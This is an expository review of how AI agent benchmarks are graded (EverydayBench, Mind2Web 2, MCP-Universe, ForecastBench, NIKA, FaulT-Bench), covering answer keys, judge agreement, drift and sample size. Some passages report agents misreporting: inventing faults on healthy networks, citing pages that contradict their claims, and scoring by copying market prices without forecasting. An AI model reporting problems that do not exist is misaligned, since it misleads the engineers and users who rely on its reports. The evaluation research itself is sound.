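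Ishmam and Marino instead built copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. Most versions imitate designs from different periods of the web, based on archived pages. Some early ones have the search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one has pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six versions. The content is the same in every version, so the researchers can attribute a change in an agent's score to the design. The answers also stay the same, so a program can do the grading.

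Agents that rely on screenshots were more vulnerable to design changes than those that read the page as text. Text-based agents coped worse after training on a single version. Training on successful runs from several versions raised the success rate of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%. Live tests would be a poor way to obtain such results, because researchers would have to wait years for enough redesigns and couldn't repeat the experiment.

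The main objection to copies is that they leave out much of what real users encounter. Akkil and colleagues mention complicated date pickers, pages that keep loading as the user scrolls, and content embedded from other sites. TimeWarp has some pop-ups, but it covers only three sites, compared with 136 in Online-Mind2Web. It also uses past designs, so an agent that handles all six versions may still fail on next year's Booking.com. Only a test on that site can show whether it does.

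### Actions that live tests avoid

Tests on live websites usually stop before the agent does anything with lasting consequences. The WebVoyager researchers excluded sites that require a login and monitored the agents for harmful actions, because they were concerned that an agent might enter private information on a public site or send a company fake requests. Excluding sites that require a login rules out most purchases and any change to a customer's account.

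Some of WebVoyager's instructions don't make this limit clear. One is to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, but the intended task was only to find one. An agent that followed the instruction literally might try to pay for a room. Akkil and colleagues changed "book" to "find".

Some Online-Mind2Web tasks require the agent to submit a form, but many of the difficult steps are in searching. Incorrect filters and sorting accounted for 58% of Operator's errors. TimeWarp's copied shop has no real seller, so the agent can complete an order and receive a confirmation code. An evaluator can use a live airline site to test whether an agent finds the right Thursday flight, but needs a copy of the site to test whether it can safely change the booking.

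## EverydayBench: fixed criteria in place of a fixed answer

An evaluator can write down what an acceptable hotel in Bali must offer, even when nobody can list every hotel that qualifies. *EverydayBench*, published in November 2026, takes this approach to 77 everyday requests, such as choosing a backpack or planning a trip. Before any agent ran, at least three people agreed on the conditions a good result must meet for each request, an average of 7.6 per request. Agents may deliver any result that meets the conditions and find it however they like.

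### A studio flat, graded three ways

In one task, the agent searches public listings for a studio flat and recommends one to three properties, with one cap on the monthly cost and another on the cash needed to move in. Two agents can recommend different buildings and both pass. When an agent finishes, the test software prompts it to enter its results in a fixed format, and they are then graded in three ways.

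The first route uses programs to check whatever can be verified from the submission alone. Suppose a flat costs $1,500 a month with one month free in the first year, and the cap is $1,400 a month. The effective monthly cost is 11 × $1,500 / 12, or $1,375, so the flat qualifies. A program can redo this calculation and check that the required fields are there, but it can't verify that the rent is $1,500.

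A model judge, GPT-5.4, compares each factual claim with the page the agent cited, as it stands at grading time. The rent and the availability date have to appear on the property's own listing. The judge records a match, a partial match or no match. If the page doesn't open, the claim counts as unverified, not false. In another task, an agent said the 2027 edition of CVPR, a computer vision conference, would be in Nashville, but the page it cited listed Seattle.

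The third route is a rubric for qualities that neither check can settle, such as whether the recommendation explains the trade-offs between the flats. Each task has 4.3 graded components on average. The same model reads the findings from the first two routes and scores each component from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. If *c*ᵢ is the score of component *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the overall score is

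$$S = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i w_i c_i$$

A run passes if *S* is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. An output in the wrong format scores zero. Reaching 85% requires an average of 4.25, so a run that scores 4 on every component gets 80% and fails. With four equally weighted components, scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 reach exactly 85%, but the run fails because of the 2. Without the minimum of 3, only five more of 1,463 runs would have passed.

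Neither the programs nor the claim checks can fail a run on their own, because a single finding, such as a dead link, may hardly matter to the user. This is reasonable for links but harder to defend for the caps, because a flat that costs more than the tenant can pay is useless to them, and a program can establish with certainty that it is over the cap.

### Results and the choice of cutoff

The researchers tested 23 configurations, each a combination of a model, a scaffold and a setting for how much the model reasons. Each configuration attempted every task once, and 32.30% of the 1,771 runs passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, shared the highest pass rate, 54.55%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra followed with 49.35%. The researchers repeated any run interrupted by a timeout or a software error, so these interruptions don't lower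 the pass rates.

The pass rates depend heavily on the 85% cutoff, as results for the 19 main configurations show (in percent):

| Overall score needed | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 53.9 | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| 80 | 44.1 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| 85 | 31.7 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| 90 | 18.4 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 95 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 15.6 |

The 54.55% figure is therefore not the share of everyday requests that the best agents can handle. The ranking is much more stable. Rankings computed with cutoffs between 75% and 90% have a correlation of at least 0.94 with the published one.

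The tasks mostly test research and writing. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% both with a browser it could operate and with search alone.

### How well the grader works

Two people independently labelled 90 claims by comparing them with the cited pages. The judge's agreement with them averaged 0.709 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, such as a partial match in place of a match. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.810. For 72 rubric scores, the judge's average agreement with people was 0.628, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.642. The rubric judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that is a modest standard, because the annotators often chose different scores despite having the same rubric, output and findings. A difference of a single point can change whether a run passes.

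The researchers also planted 472 faults in agents' outputs, and the judge detected 90.7% of them. It caught 97.4% of citations swapped for a page from another site, but only 85.8% of changes to a single value, such as a price. A simpler judge that used the rubric without separate claim checks caught 83.1% of all faults. This comparison is incomplete because a judge could catch every fault by flagging every claim. The researchers tested only the full judge on unaltered claims, and it wrongly flagged 14 of 120.

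That false alarm rate is a better reason than dead links not to let claim checks fail a run by themselves. If the errors are independent, a result with ten correct claims has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − (106/120)¹⁰).

### The same outputs a month later

To measure drift, the researchers stored one set of outputs for all 77 tasks and graded it three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Inconsistent judging is an unlikely cause, since five gradings of another set of outputs all gave scores between 85.52% and 86.26%. Changes to the web probably caused the drop, though some of it may reflect pages that had disappeared or blocked the grader rather than facts that had changed.

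Drift could affect pass rates more than average scores. If every run lost five points, only runs that had scored at least 90% would still reach the 85% needed to pass. According to the table, the overall pass rate would fall from 31.7% to 18.4%. Actual losses would be uneven, because rents change faster than most facts.

New runs didn't show the same decline. The researchers ran three agents based on OpenAI's Codex twice, 30 days apart, and graded each set of runs promptly. Scores did not fall systematically, and the ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between two agents (87.4%) had the same outcome both times. A random ranking of three agents would repeat one time in six, but the gaps between these agents were large compared with the changes from one run to the next. The criteria apparently went out of date much less than the answers did,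 which is the aim of the design.

Evaluators who use live pages should run all agents in the same period and grade each one after the same short delay. If they grade one agent's outputs immediately and another's after a month, the second agent could lose about 7.6 points from the delay alone.

### Which date should count?

Suppose an agent correctly reports on Monday that a studio costs $1,400, and the landlord raises the rent on Friday. A grader who opens the listing on Saturday will find that the claim no longer matches it. EverydayBench accepts this because an outdated recommendation is less useful to someone who acts on it. But a tenant who read the recommendation on Monday evening received a correct answer. The evaluator chose to wait until Saturday, and the agent could not have known about the delay.

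Rewarding results that last has some merit, since an agent might sensibly prefer a building with six vacant studios to one with a single vacant flat that will be gone tomorrow. To test this, an evaluator could tell the agent that the user will decide in three days, and then grade every result after three days.

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also grades changing answers by criteria, but it fixes the evidence at the time of the answer. Its software saves a copy of each page an agent cites, and the judge reads that copy. An answer that gives Monday's rent therefore stays correct even if the rent later changes, and an evaluator can regrade it from the same evidence. Saving the pages is the better choice for measuring whether an agent worked accurately.

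*Mind2Web 2* has 130 search tasks, each with its own grading program that breaks an answer down into an average of 34 yes-or-no checks. The researchers report that these checks are 99% correct. A human evaluator disagreed with 35 of 720 verdicts, but one of the grading programs' developers reviewed those disagreements, and the researchers then attributed 27 of them to mistakes by the evaluator. The review covered only the disagreements, so it could not find verdicts that the program and the evaluator both got wrong.

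The high accuracy is also partly due to the choice of tasks. *Mind2Web 2* excludes answers that change constantly, such as exchange rates, and vague terms such as "good". A rubric score for how well a recommendation weighs trade-offs would not fit these limits. The benchmark's criteria still needed updating, and in October 2025 Gou and colleagues replaced fixed time periods in several tasks with relative ones.

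The two benchmarks also treat unreachable pages differently. *Mind2Web 2* counts a claim as unsupported if its cited page can't be reached, although people can first open pages that block the software. EverydayBench's "unverified" label is milder, but it could also benefit an agent that invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that citing a source that doesn't support a claim is a different failure from citing one that doesn't exist. If the evaluator tries to save each page on the day of the answer, fewer real pages will have vanished, so a missing page will be stronger evidence that the agent invented the address.

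A third option is to grade what the agent saw. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides 200 long tasks on live websites, with an average of 6.1 criteria each. A model judge reads the run's screenshots and actions and decides on each criterion separately. Its verdicts on whole tasks agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.849, compared with 0.508 for Online-Mind2Web's judge, which gives a single overall verdict. However, all the labelled runs came from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Stored screenshots don't change when the site does, but they can't show a cheaper flat on a page the agent never opened.

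Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in April, meeting every criterion in 44.5% of the tasks. In September, *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gave a new model's score as 66.3%, 21.8 points above the strongest competitor. That puts the competitor at 44.5%, the same as the April figure, so the report probably compared runs from different months. Drift is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but it could easily explain one of two or three points.

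### Needs the user did not state

EverydayBench's curators also wrote criteria, which agents don't see, for things that users would expect but don't ask for. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice on preparing for cold weather. In four high-scoring configurations, missed needs accounted for 29% of the components that scored below 5.

Some of these needs are hard to dispute. One user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term letting and asks for a quick check of the market. Any buyer would want to know that the city restricts short-term letting of whole homes whose owners don't live there, because the plan could fail even in a good market. GPT-6 Sol noted only that the property must be legally eligible and did not check the local rules.

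Other criteria are closer to the curators' own taste. Another user asked for one of three gifts to be recommended based on price, rating, number of reviews and relevance. To earn a 5, the answer also had to name a disadvantage of the recommended gift compared with a specific runner-up. Claude Opus 5.5 left this out and got a 4. Some users would want that comparison, but others just want to know which gift to buy.

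Agreement between annotators doesn't show whether the curators chose the right criteria, because both annotators worked from the same rubric. A better test would be to have a second group write criteria for the same requests and count how many verdicts change. WebJudge avoids the problem by adding no requirements of its own, but it could pass a report on the cabin that never mentions the law. EverydayBench could publish separate scores for stated and unstated needs so that readers can decide how much weight to give the curators' judgment.

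### What 77 tasks can distinguish

A pass rate of 54.55% means 42 of 77 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar requests, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise because all agents attempt the same tasks, but a gap of a few points is still weak evidence that one agent is better. If two agents got different verdicts on 20 tasks, one would have to pass at least 15 of them, for a lead of ten tasks or 13 points, before the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance fell below 5%. The two leaders are four tasks ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

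Results for individual task types are even weaker evidence. The researchers conclude that no system dominates every kind of work, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol leads on lookup tasks with 56.25%. That score means it passed nine of the 16 tasks, while several other systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, passed eight. The leads in planning and in building custom files or tools are also only one task each.

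Larger gaps can be real and still have more than one cause. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 tasks with Codex but only ten with another scaffold, Qwen Code, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The researchers attribute it to the scaffold, but Luna also ran at high reasoning effort in Codex and medium effort in Qwen Code. Raising GPT-6 Sol from medium to high effort in Codex increased its pass rate from 28.57% to 38.96%. The scaffold probably matters, but estimating how much fairly would require running Luna at the same effort in both.

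## Answer keys computed when the test is run

To ask about changing facts, an evaluator can store a procedure for finding the answer instead of the answer itself. The grader carries out the procedure during the test, so the key changes with the data. GAIA avoids outdated answers by asking only for stable facts, and EverydayBench checks changing claims against the pages an agent cites. With a computed key, an evaluator can check a changing number without relying on the agent's sources.

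### A function for each question

*Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this method ground-truth-as-code. The paper, from Adobe, tests agents that answer questions about a business's customer data. Each question comes with a Python function that produces the expected answer. The idea comes from tests of systems that turn English questions into database queries. WikiSQL, a 2017 benchmark, was among the first to run the generated query and compare its result with the correct result, instead of comparing the query's text with that of a correct query.

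One of Adobe's example questions is "what were last week's audience sizes?" An audience is a group of customers with something in common, such as a recent purchase. Suppose a shop has four audiences. If the evaluator stores their sizes today, the key will be wrong next week, because "last week" will then mean different days. A function could instead do the following:

1. Read today's date and work out when last week began and ended.
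2. Query the customer database for the size of each audience in that week.
3. Return four labelled numbers, such as 12,400 new customers, 8,150 regular customers, 3,020 lapsed customers and 640 loyalty members.

The test software runs the agent and the function in parallel, so that both work from roughly the same data.

### Scoring separate claims

The agent may answer with a paragraph, a list or a table. To keep the format from affecting the score, a language model breaks the reply into separate factual claims. It does the same with the function's output, keeping only the facts relevant to the question, and then pairs the claims that agree. Each claim can be paired only once, and there is no partial credit.

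Suppose the agent gives the right size for the first three audiences but reports 460 loyalty members instead of 640. It also adds that the shop's total audience grew by 3%. The agent has stated five facts, the key holds four, and three match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{3}{4+5-3} = 0.50$$

Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the key, and recall is the share of the key's facts that the agent reported. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct facts in the agent's answer and the key combined. The wrong loyalty figure therefore counts against the agent twice, once as an unmatched claim and once as a missing fact. The growth figure lowers precision even if it is true, because the key contains nothing to match it. Tamhane and colleagues intend this, since a good answer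 should contain only relevant facts, but a useful extra fact therefore lowers the score as much as an invented one.

These scores show which facts the agent got wrong, but the framework also rates qualities such as tone and conciseness, and those ratings can hide factual errors in the overall score. In one case, the agent had to plan a model to predict which credit card customers would default, and it chose the wrong datasets and the wrong definition of default. About five of its 14 claims matched the 12 facts in the key, for an accuracy of 0.24, or 2.1 on the framework's scale from 0 to 9. Its overall score was 5.1, higher than any of its three factual scores, so its 8.5 for tone and 8.0 for clarity must have raised it.

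### Agreement with experts

To validate the method, three experts rated an agent's responses to 55 requests. For each request, the agent had to identify what kind of model the user needed and find the right datasets. Pass-or-fail verdicts could be compared for 53 of the requests. The validation compared three graders. One had a function for working out the answer, one had written instructions for doing so, and one had no key and had to devise its own criteria.

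Their measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *TP* be the number of responses that both the grader and the experts passed, and *TN* the number that both failed. *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of false passes and false fails. The coefficient is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and −1 for complete disagreement. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

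| Key | MCC | Correct verdicts (of 53) | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 0.427 | 34 | 19 | 0 |
| Written instructions | 0.331 | 33 | 18 | 2 |
| None | −0.379 | 17 | 16 | 20 |

The researchers report that the function improved the coefficient by 29% over written instructions. The function produced only one more correct verdict, which could easily be chance. It also used 16% fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

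A coefficient of 0.427 is modest. The grader with the function accepted 44 responses, and the experts agreed on 25 of them, a precision of 0.568. It accepted 19 of the 28 responses the experts failed. By the formula in the first section, a grader with these error rates would shrink a true ten-point difference between two agents to about three points.

The grader without a key checked responses only against the final checks written into the agent's own instructions, not against the data. It gave half as many correct verdicts as the grader with a key, so it clearly needed some kind of key.

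The study doesn't test the main advantage of ground-truth-as-code, which is that computed keys stay correct as data change. The database was synthetic, with 30,000 customers and decoys such as a dataset labelled as covering six months that held only two weeks of records. In the credit card case, the function retrieved a specification that the researchers had stored beforehand, rather than calculating an answer from the data. They write that functions which recompute answers from live data could use the same interface. The experiment therefore compared ways of presenting a key to a grader. The agent and the grader both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could have made the grader more lenient.

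### Fetching current prices and counts

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) fetches correct answers from live services, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. The benchmark has 231 tasks, which agents carry out through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data.

Luo and colleagues wrote 84 checking programs. Four check the format of a reply, and 32 compare it with stored answers, such as past share prices. The other 48 look up the right answer at grading time, for example the price of a future flight, the weather in a given place or the number of issues in a GitHub project. They chose programs over model judges partly because a judge's knowledge is fixed when its training ends. That is a good reason to avoid a judge that answers from memory, but it doesn't apply to a judge that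 can open the relevant page.

In August 2025, GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at 43.7%, followed by Grok-4 at 33.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 29.4%. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports 44.2% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents.

The results are weak evidence that the fetched answers are usually correct. If they were often wrong, agents should pass those checks less often than the checks with stored answers. But nine of the 15 models compared did better on the fetched ones, including GPT-5, with 66.0% against 61.9%. The evidence is weak because the two kinds of check cover different tasks.

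### Letting events supply the key

Forecasting benchmarks use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so there is no answer key when the agent answers. *FutureX* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three universities, produces about 500 questions a week from 195 websites. One template is for questions about which car will hold a given place in a Chinese review site's rankings on a given date. The software runs every agent several days before that date, with a limit of 30 minutes per question, and stores the predictions. Once the date arrives, the software visits the website at four set times a day, and a language model extracts the answer from the page.

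The answer doesn't exist yet when the agent is asked the question, so the agent can't find a leaked copy, as it can with BrowseComp. The key can still be wrong if the model extracts the figure for another date, so the software gives the model the question and the date along with the page. FutureX removes sites that block the software from the benchmark.

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, release 1,000 questions every two weeks and ask for probabilities. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Others come from datasets, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score is

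$$B = (f - o)^2$$

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The leaderboard now converts the Brier score, *B*, to a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √*B*) × 100%. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of 50%.

Some of ForecastBench's answer keys change after the agent has answered. The benchmark scores dataset questions against the latest published figures, so a revision can change an old score. Until a market question is settled, it compares the agent's forecast with the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. This allows early results, but it rewards agreement with a crowd that may turn out to be wrong.

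AI forecasters have improved quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better, scoring 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from the company Cassi AI.

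This comparison is less direct than it sounds. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.)

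A more serious problem is that forecasters see the current market price on market questions and can copy it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price, and that none had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Although the answer key is correct, this is a failure of task validity, because an agent can score well on these questions without forecasting.

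*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on 229 ForecastBench questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026. The paper's own small model had a Brier score of 0.151, better than Kimi K2.6's 0.175 and GPT-5.5's 0.184. These scores can't be compared with GPT-4.5's 0.101 because the questions are different. On FutureX, Kimi K2.6 led with 84.7% on single-choice questions and 75.1% on those with several answers. These appear to be the two easiest of FutureX's four levels. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) reports that the two easiest levels together count for only 30% of the official score.

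Chai and colleagues also examined 150 runs on 30 prediction-market questions. Agents predicted the outcome correctly about as often in runs with reasoning errors as in runs without them. With only 30 outcomes, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But a single event is a poor test of reasoning, because even a perfectly judged forecast of 70% will look wrong three times in ten. Evaluators need many questions to separate skill from luck, and they have to wait for the answers. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that benchmarks built from past events avoid the wait but usually give up access to the live web.

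### Where computed keys fail

Starting an agent and a function together doesn't ensure that they read the same data. The function may finish in a second, while the agent may not look up the number until ten minutes later. If a value changes at random moments, once every *T* minutes on average, the chance that it changes at least once during a gap of *d* minutes is

$$1 - e^{-d/T}$$

An air fare that changes every four hours has a 4% chance of changing in a ten-minute gap between the agent's lookup and the computation of the answer key. A share price that changes every minute is almost certain to change in that time. Last week's audience sizes are less likely to change because the week is over, although late records can still alter them. An evaluator could compute the key before and after the agent runs and discard the task if the results differ.

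The function can also contain the same mistake the agent makes. If its author forgot that some customers have two accounts, the function counts them twice, so it passes an agent that does the same and fails one that counts correctly. Tamhane and colleagues rely on experts to write and review the functions. A stronger safeguard would be to have a second person calculate the answer another way, such as from the purchase records, though this won't help if both methods depend on the same faulty data.

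Changes to a service's interface cause fewer problems when they are obvious. If a company renames a function that the answer key calls, the key stops with an error and the evaluator knows to repair it. But if "audience size" keeps its name and starts to exclude customers who have opted out of email, the key may return a believable number for the wrong quantity.

The method also requires a question that a program can answer, such as how many customers are in each audience, rather than which audience the shop should advertise to. Even when a program can answer the question, writing the code takes more expert time than writing instructions.

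Computed keys are riskiest when the agent changes the data. Suppose the shop asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from an audience and report its new size. The agent also deletes 500 genuine customers, then correctly reports how many are left. A function that computes the key by counting the audience afterwards gets the same number, so the agent passes despite the wrong deletions.

Recomputing can also make a correct action look wrong. If an agent moves a passenger to the cheapest Thursday flight and takes the last seat at that fare, a function that looks for the cheapest flight afterwards will return a different one. The evaluator has to work out the required final state from the data as they were before the agent acted, then check whether the agent produced it. Some of MCP-Universe's programs inspect what an agent has done, for example by looking for a new branch (a separate line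 of work) in a GitHub project. Like WebArena's check on the newest post, this can't rule out damage elsewhere.

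## NIKA and FaulT-Bench: diagnosing faults in emulated computer networks

An answer key computed after an agent has acted can include the agent's own mistakes. In network troubleshooting benchmarks, evaluators avoid this by causing the fault themselves and recording it before the agent starts.

In a computer network, switches and routers pass data between machines. Troubleshooting usually starts with a complaint, such as "nobody in the Leeds office can reach the payroll server". An engineer checks which machines still respond, traces the route the data takes, and reads logs and settings until they know which device is at fault and why.

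Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced NIKA, a benchmark for agents that troubleshoot networks, in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*. They consider production networks, the ones people rely on, unsuitable for such tests because of safety, privacy and reproducibility. Disconnecting a real switch would cut off everyone connected through it. The agent might see customers' traffic and the company's security settings. Traffic also changes constantly, so a second agent wouldn't face the same incident as the first.

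NIKA instead uses Kathará, an open-source emulator that runs each network device in its own container. The routing software is real, but the cables and hardware are not. Agents can use more than 30 tools to test connections, read routing tables and run commands on a device.

### How a planted fault becomes the key

The evaluator starts a working network, generates ordinary traffic and then breaks something, for example by turning off a port, entering a wrong setting or overloading a processor. NIKA's answer key records the fault as a device, a component and a root cause. For example, the key is (switch1, eth0, link_down) if the evaluator takes down port eth0 on a switch, and (router2, OSPF, wrong_area) if a router has the wrong area number in OSPF, a protocol routers use to exchange routes.

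Nobody has to investigate the network to write this key, because the fault was planted. The Veritas researchers likewise knew which identity check was missing from a banking run because they had deleted it. The key also stays correct whatever the agent does. If the agent restarts a router and the symptoms disappear, the planted fault is still the right answer.

NIKA grades separately whether the agent detects a fault, locates it, and identifies its cause. If a port is off and the agent finds the right port but blames a damaged cable, it gets credit only for detection and location.

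The benchmark has 54 kinds of fault, including broken links, wrong settings, overloaded machines and attacks. Combining them with five types of network, four of which come in three sizes, gives 640 incidents. The researchers used 150 incidents in their evaluation and ran each model twice, with the faults on randomly chosen devices. The results (in percent) were:

| Model | Detection | Location | Cause |
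|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 68.7 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0 | 36.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

These scores date from December 2025 and are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern of errors is more useful. GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of faults caused by overload and similar strains on the network. In those cases it often gave a vague explanation such as "link unstable", even when the counters showed corrupted or dropped data. When the researchers increased the average network size from 11 devices to 101, detection stayed about the same, but finding the location and cause became harder.

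Better procedures have since raised the scores. In *SADE*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks a network in a set order, from the physical links up to the applications. On 523 NIKA incidents, it scored 0.77 for root causes on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Claude Code scored 0.55 with the same language model, so the procedure accounts for the difference. NIKA's original agent, with GPT-5, scored 0.40. The researchers had developed SADE on a separate network that covered 36 of the 54 kinds of fault, so the result is stronger evidence that the procedure works on new networks than that it works on new kinds of fault.

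Planting a fault can also go wrong. The researchers had set aside 532 incidents for the test, but NIKA's software skipped nine of them when it set up the networks. They could exclude those nine because they knew about them. But if a fault fails to take effect and nobody notices, the answer key describes a problem that doesn't exist, and an agent that correctly finds nothing scores zero.

### Why the key needs healthy networks

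Every NIKA incident contains a fault, so an agent that always answered "there is a fault" would score 100% on detection, 11 points more than GPT-5.

Let *h* be the share of test networks that are healthy, *d* the share of real faults that the agent detects, and *f* the share of healthy networks on which it reports a fault. Its detection score is

$$D = (1-h)\,d + h\,(1-f)$$

If *h* is zero, *f* disappears from the formula. An agent that raises an alarm on every healthy network then gets the same score as one that never does. Changing the grader can't fix this, because "nothing is wrong" is never the right answer. In a real company, a false diagnosis can send engineers to repair a working device while the actual problem continues.

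*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes healthy networks. It has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks. Each scenario comes with a ticket, a written report like those users send to a help desk. In 80 scenarios, the ticket accurately describes a planted fault. In 24 it names the wrong device, and in another 24 it gives the wrong cause. The other 72 tickets report a fault on a healthy network, so an agent that always reported a fault would be wrong on 36% of the scenarios.

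One false ticket describes a connection to an office's gateway, the router that links the office to the rest of the network, that "drops out for a few seconds at random". The ticket gives a failing port on router4 as a possible cause and includes a request to confirm the fault. But a computer in that office reaches the gateway without losing any data, and the port is stable, so the agent should report that there is no fault.

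### Checking that a fault exists, and that none does

Each scenario file contains the commands that create the fault and a test that must confirm it. The benchmark's software runs this test after planting the fault and before starting the agent. In one scenario, the evaluator changes a computer's network mask, the setting that determines which addresses it treats as local. The computer's gateway then falls outside the local range, so the computer can no longer reach it. The agent sees only the ticket and an overview of the network's layout, not the commands, the test or the answer.

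Showing that a network is healthy is harder than proving a fault with one failed connection, because a fault can remain however many connections succeed. Tseng and colleagues checked the behaviour reported in each false ticket. They also documented deliberate restrictions, such as a rule that stops one office from reaching another, so that the answer key wouldn't list them as faults. Three of the researchers verified the tickets.

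These checks are more convincing on an emulated network because the evaluators built it and know that they planted no fault. On a real network, a few minutes of successful tests would be weak evidence against a fault that appears "at random". But five of the eight networks reproduce designs that practitioners had published for training, and these may contain unnoticed flaws. The researchers' checks cover only the reported symptom, so they could miss such flaws.

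### False alarms on healthy networks

The researchers tested three agents: SADE and Claude Code, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and NIKA's original agent with GPT-5. A model judge compared each diagnosis with the answer key and scored it from 0 to 1, with 70% of the score for the correct diagnosis and 30% for the explanation. On accurate tickets, the agents averaged between 0.91 and 0.94, so these tickets do little to distinguish them. Misleading tickets made little difference as long as the network had a real fault. The average was 0.96 when the ticket blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause.

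On healthy networks, the agents did worse. Each one made three attempts at the 72 scenarios, which gives 216 runs:

| Agent | Reported a fault | Gave no answer | Found nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 51 | 6 | 159 |
| NIKA's agent with GPT-5 | 33 | 7 | 176 |
| Claude Code | 21 | 18 | 177 |

Of the runs that produced an answer, SADE wrongly reported a fault in 24%, NIKA's agent in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. Across all runs, however, Claude Code and NIKA's agent gave the correct answer almost equally often, because Claude Code had fewer false alarms but more runs that reached the 20-turn limit without an answer. An engineer may well prefer no answer to a wrong one, but in either case they don't learn that the network is fine.

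SADE, which did best on NIKA, had the most false alarms here. The researchers think its detailed procedures for finding faults also give it more ways to find something to blame. That explanation is plausible, and the finding is credible because SADE is their own agent. In the recorded runs, the agents usually established that the reported problem did not exist, but then kept looking until they found a harmless peculiarity of the network and reported it as the cause.

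Hè (2026) argues in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* that a language model's errors build up over a long diagnosis. Hè proposes that the model only translate the network's records into logical rules, and that a conventional program work out what follows from them. Every frontier agent Hè tested located faults more accurately with this program as a tool. But SADE's results show that locating faults more accurately doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms.

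### The wording of the ticket

Tseng and colleagues also rewrote each of the 72 false tickets in five ways without changing the network. When a non-technical user confidently blamed a particular part, the agents reported a fault in 16% of the runs they answered, about the same as with the original tickets. When the user sounded unsure about the cause, the rate rose to 35%. Removing addresses and device names as well raised it to 47%.

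The researchers' explanation is that an agent can test a specific claim and find it false. If a ticket says that the port behind 192.168.200.1 is failing, the agent can check that port, but it has nothing specific to rule out if the ticket says only that "the gateway thing" keeps hiccuping.

Claude Code was the most sensitive to wording. With the vaguest tickets, it gave no answer in 49% of runs and reported a fault in 74% of the rest, so it correctly found nothing wrong in about 13% of all runs. SADE did so in about 61%. A ranking based on the original tickets would therefore poorly predict which agent handles vague ones best.

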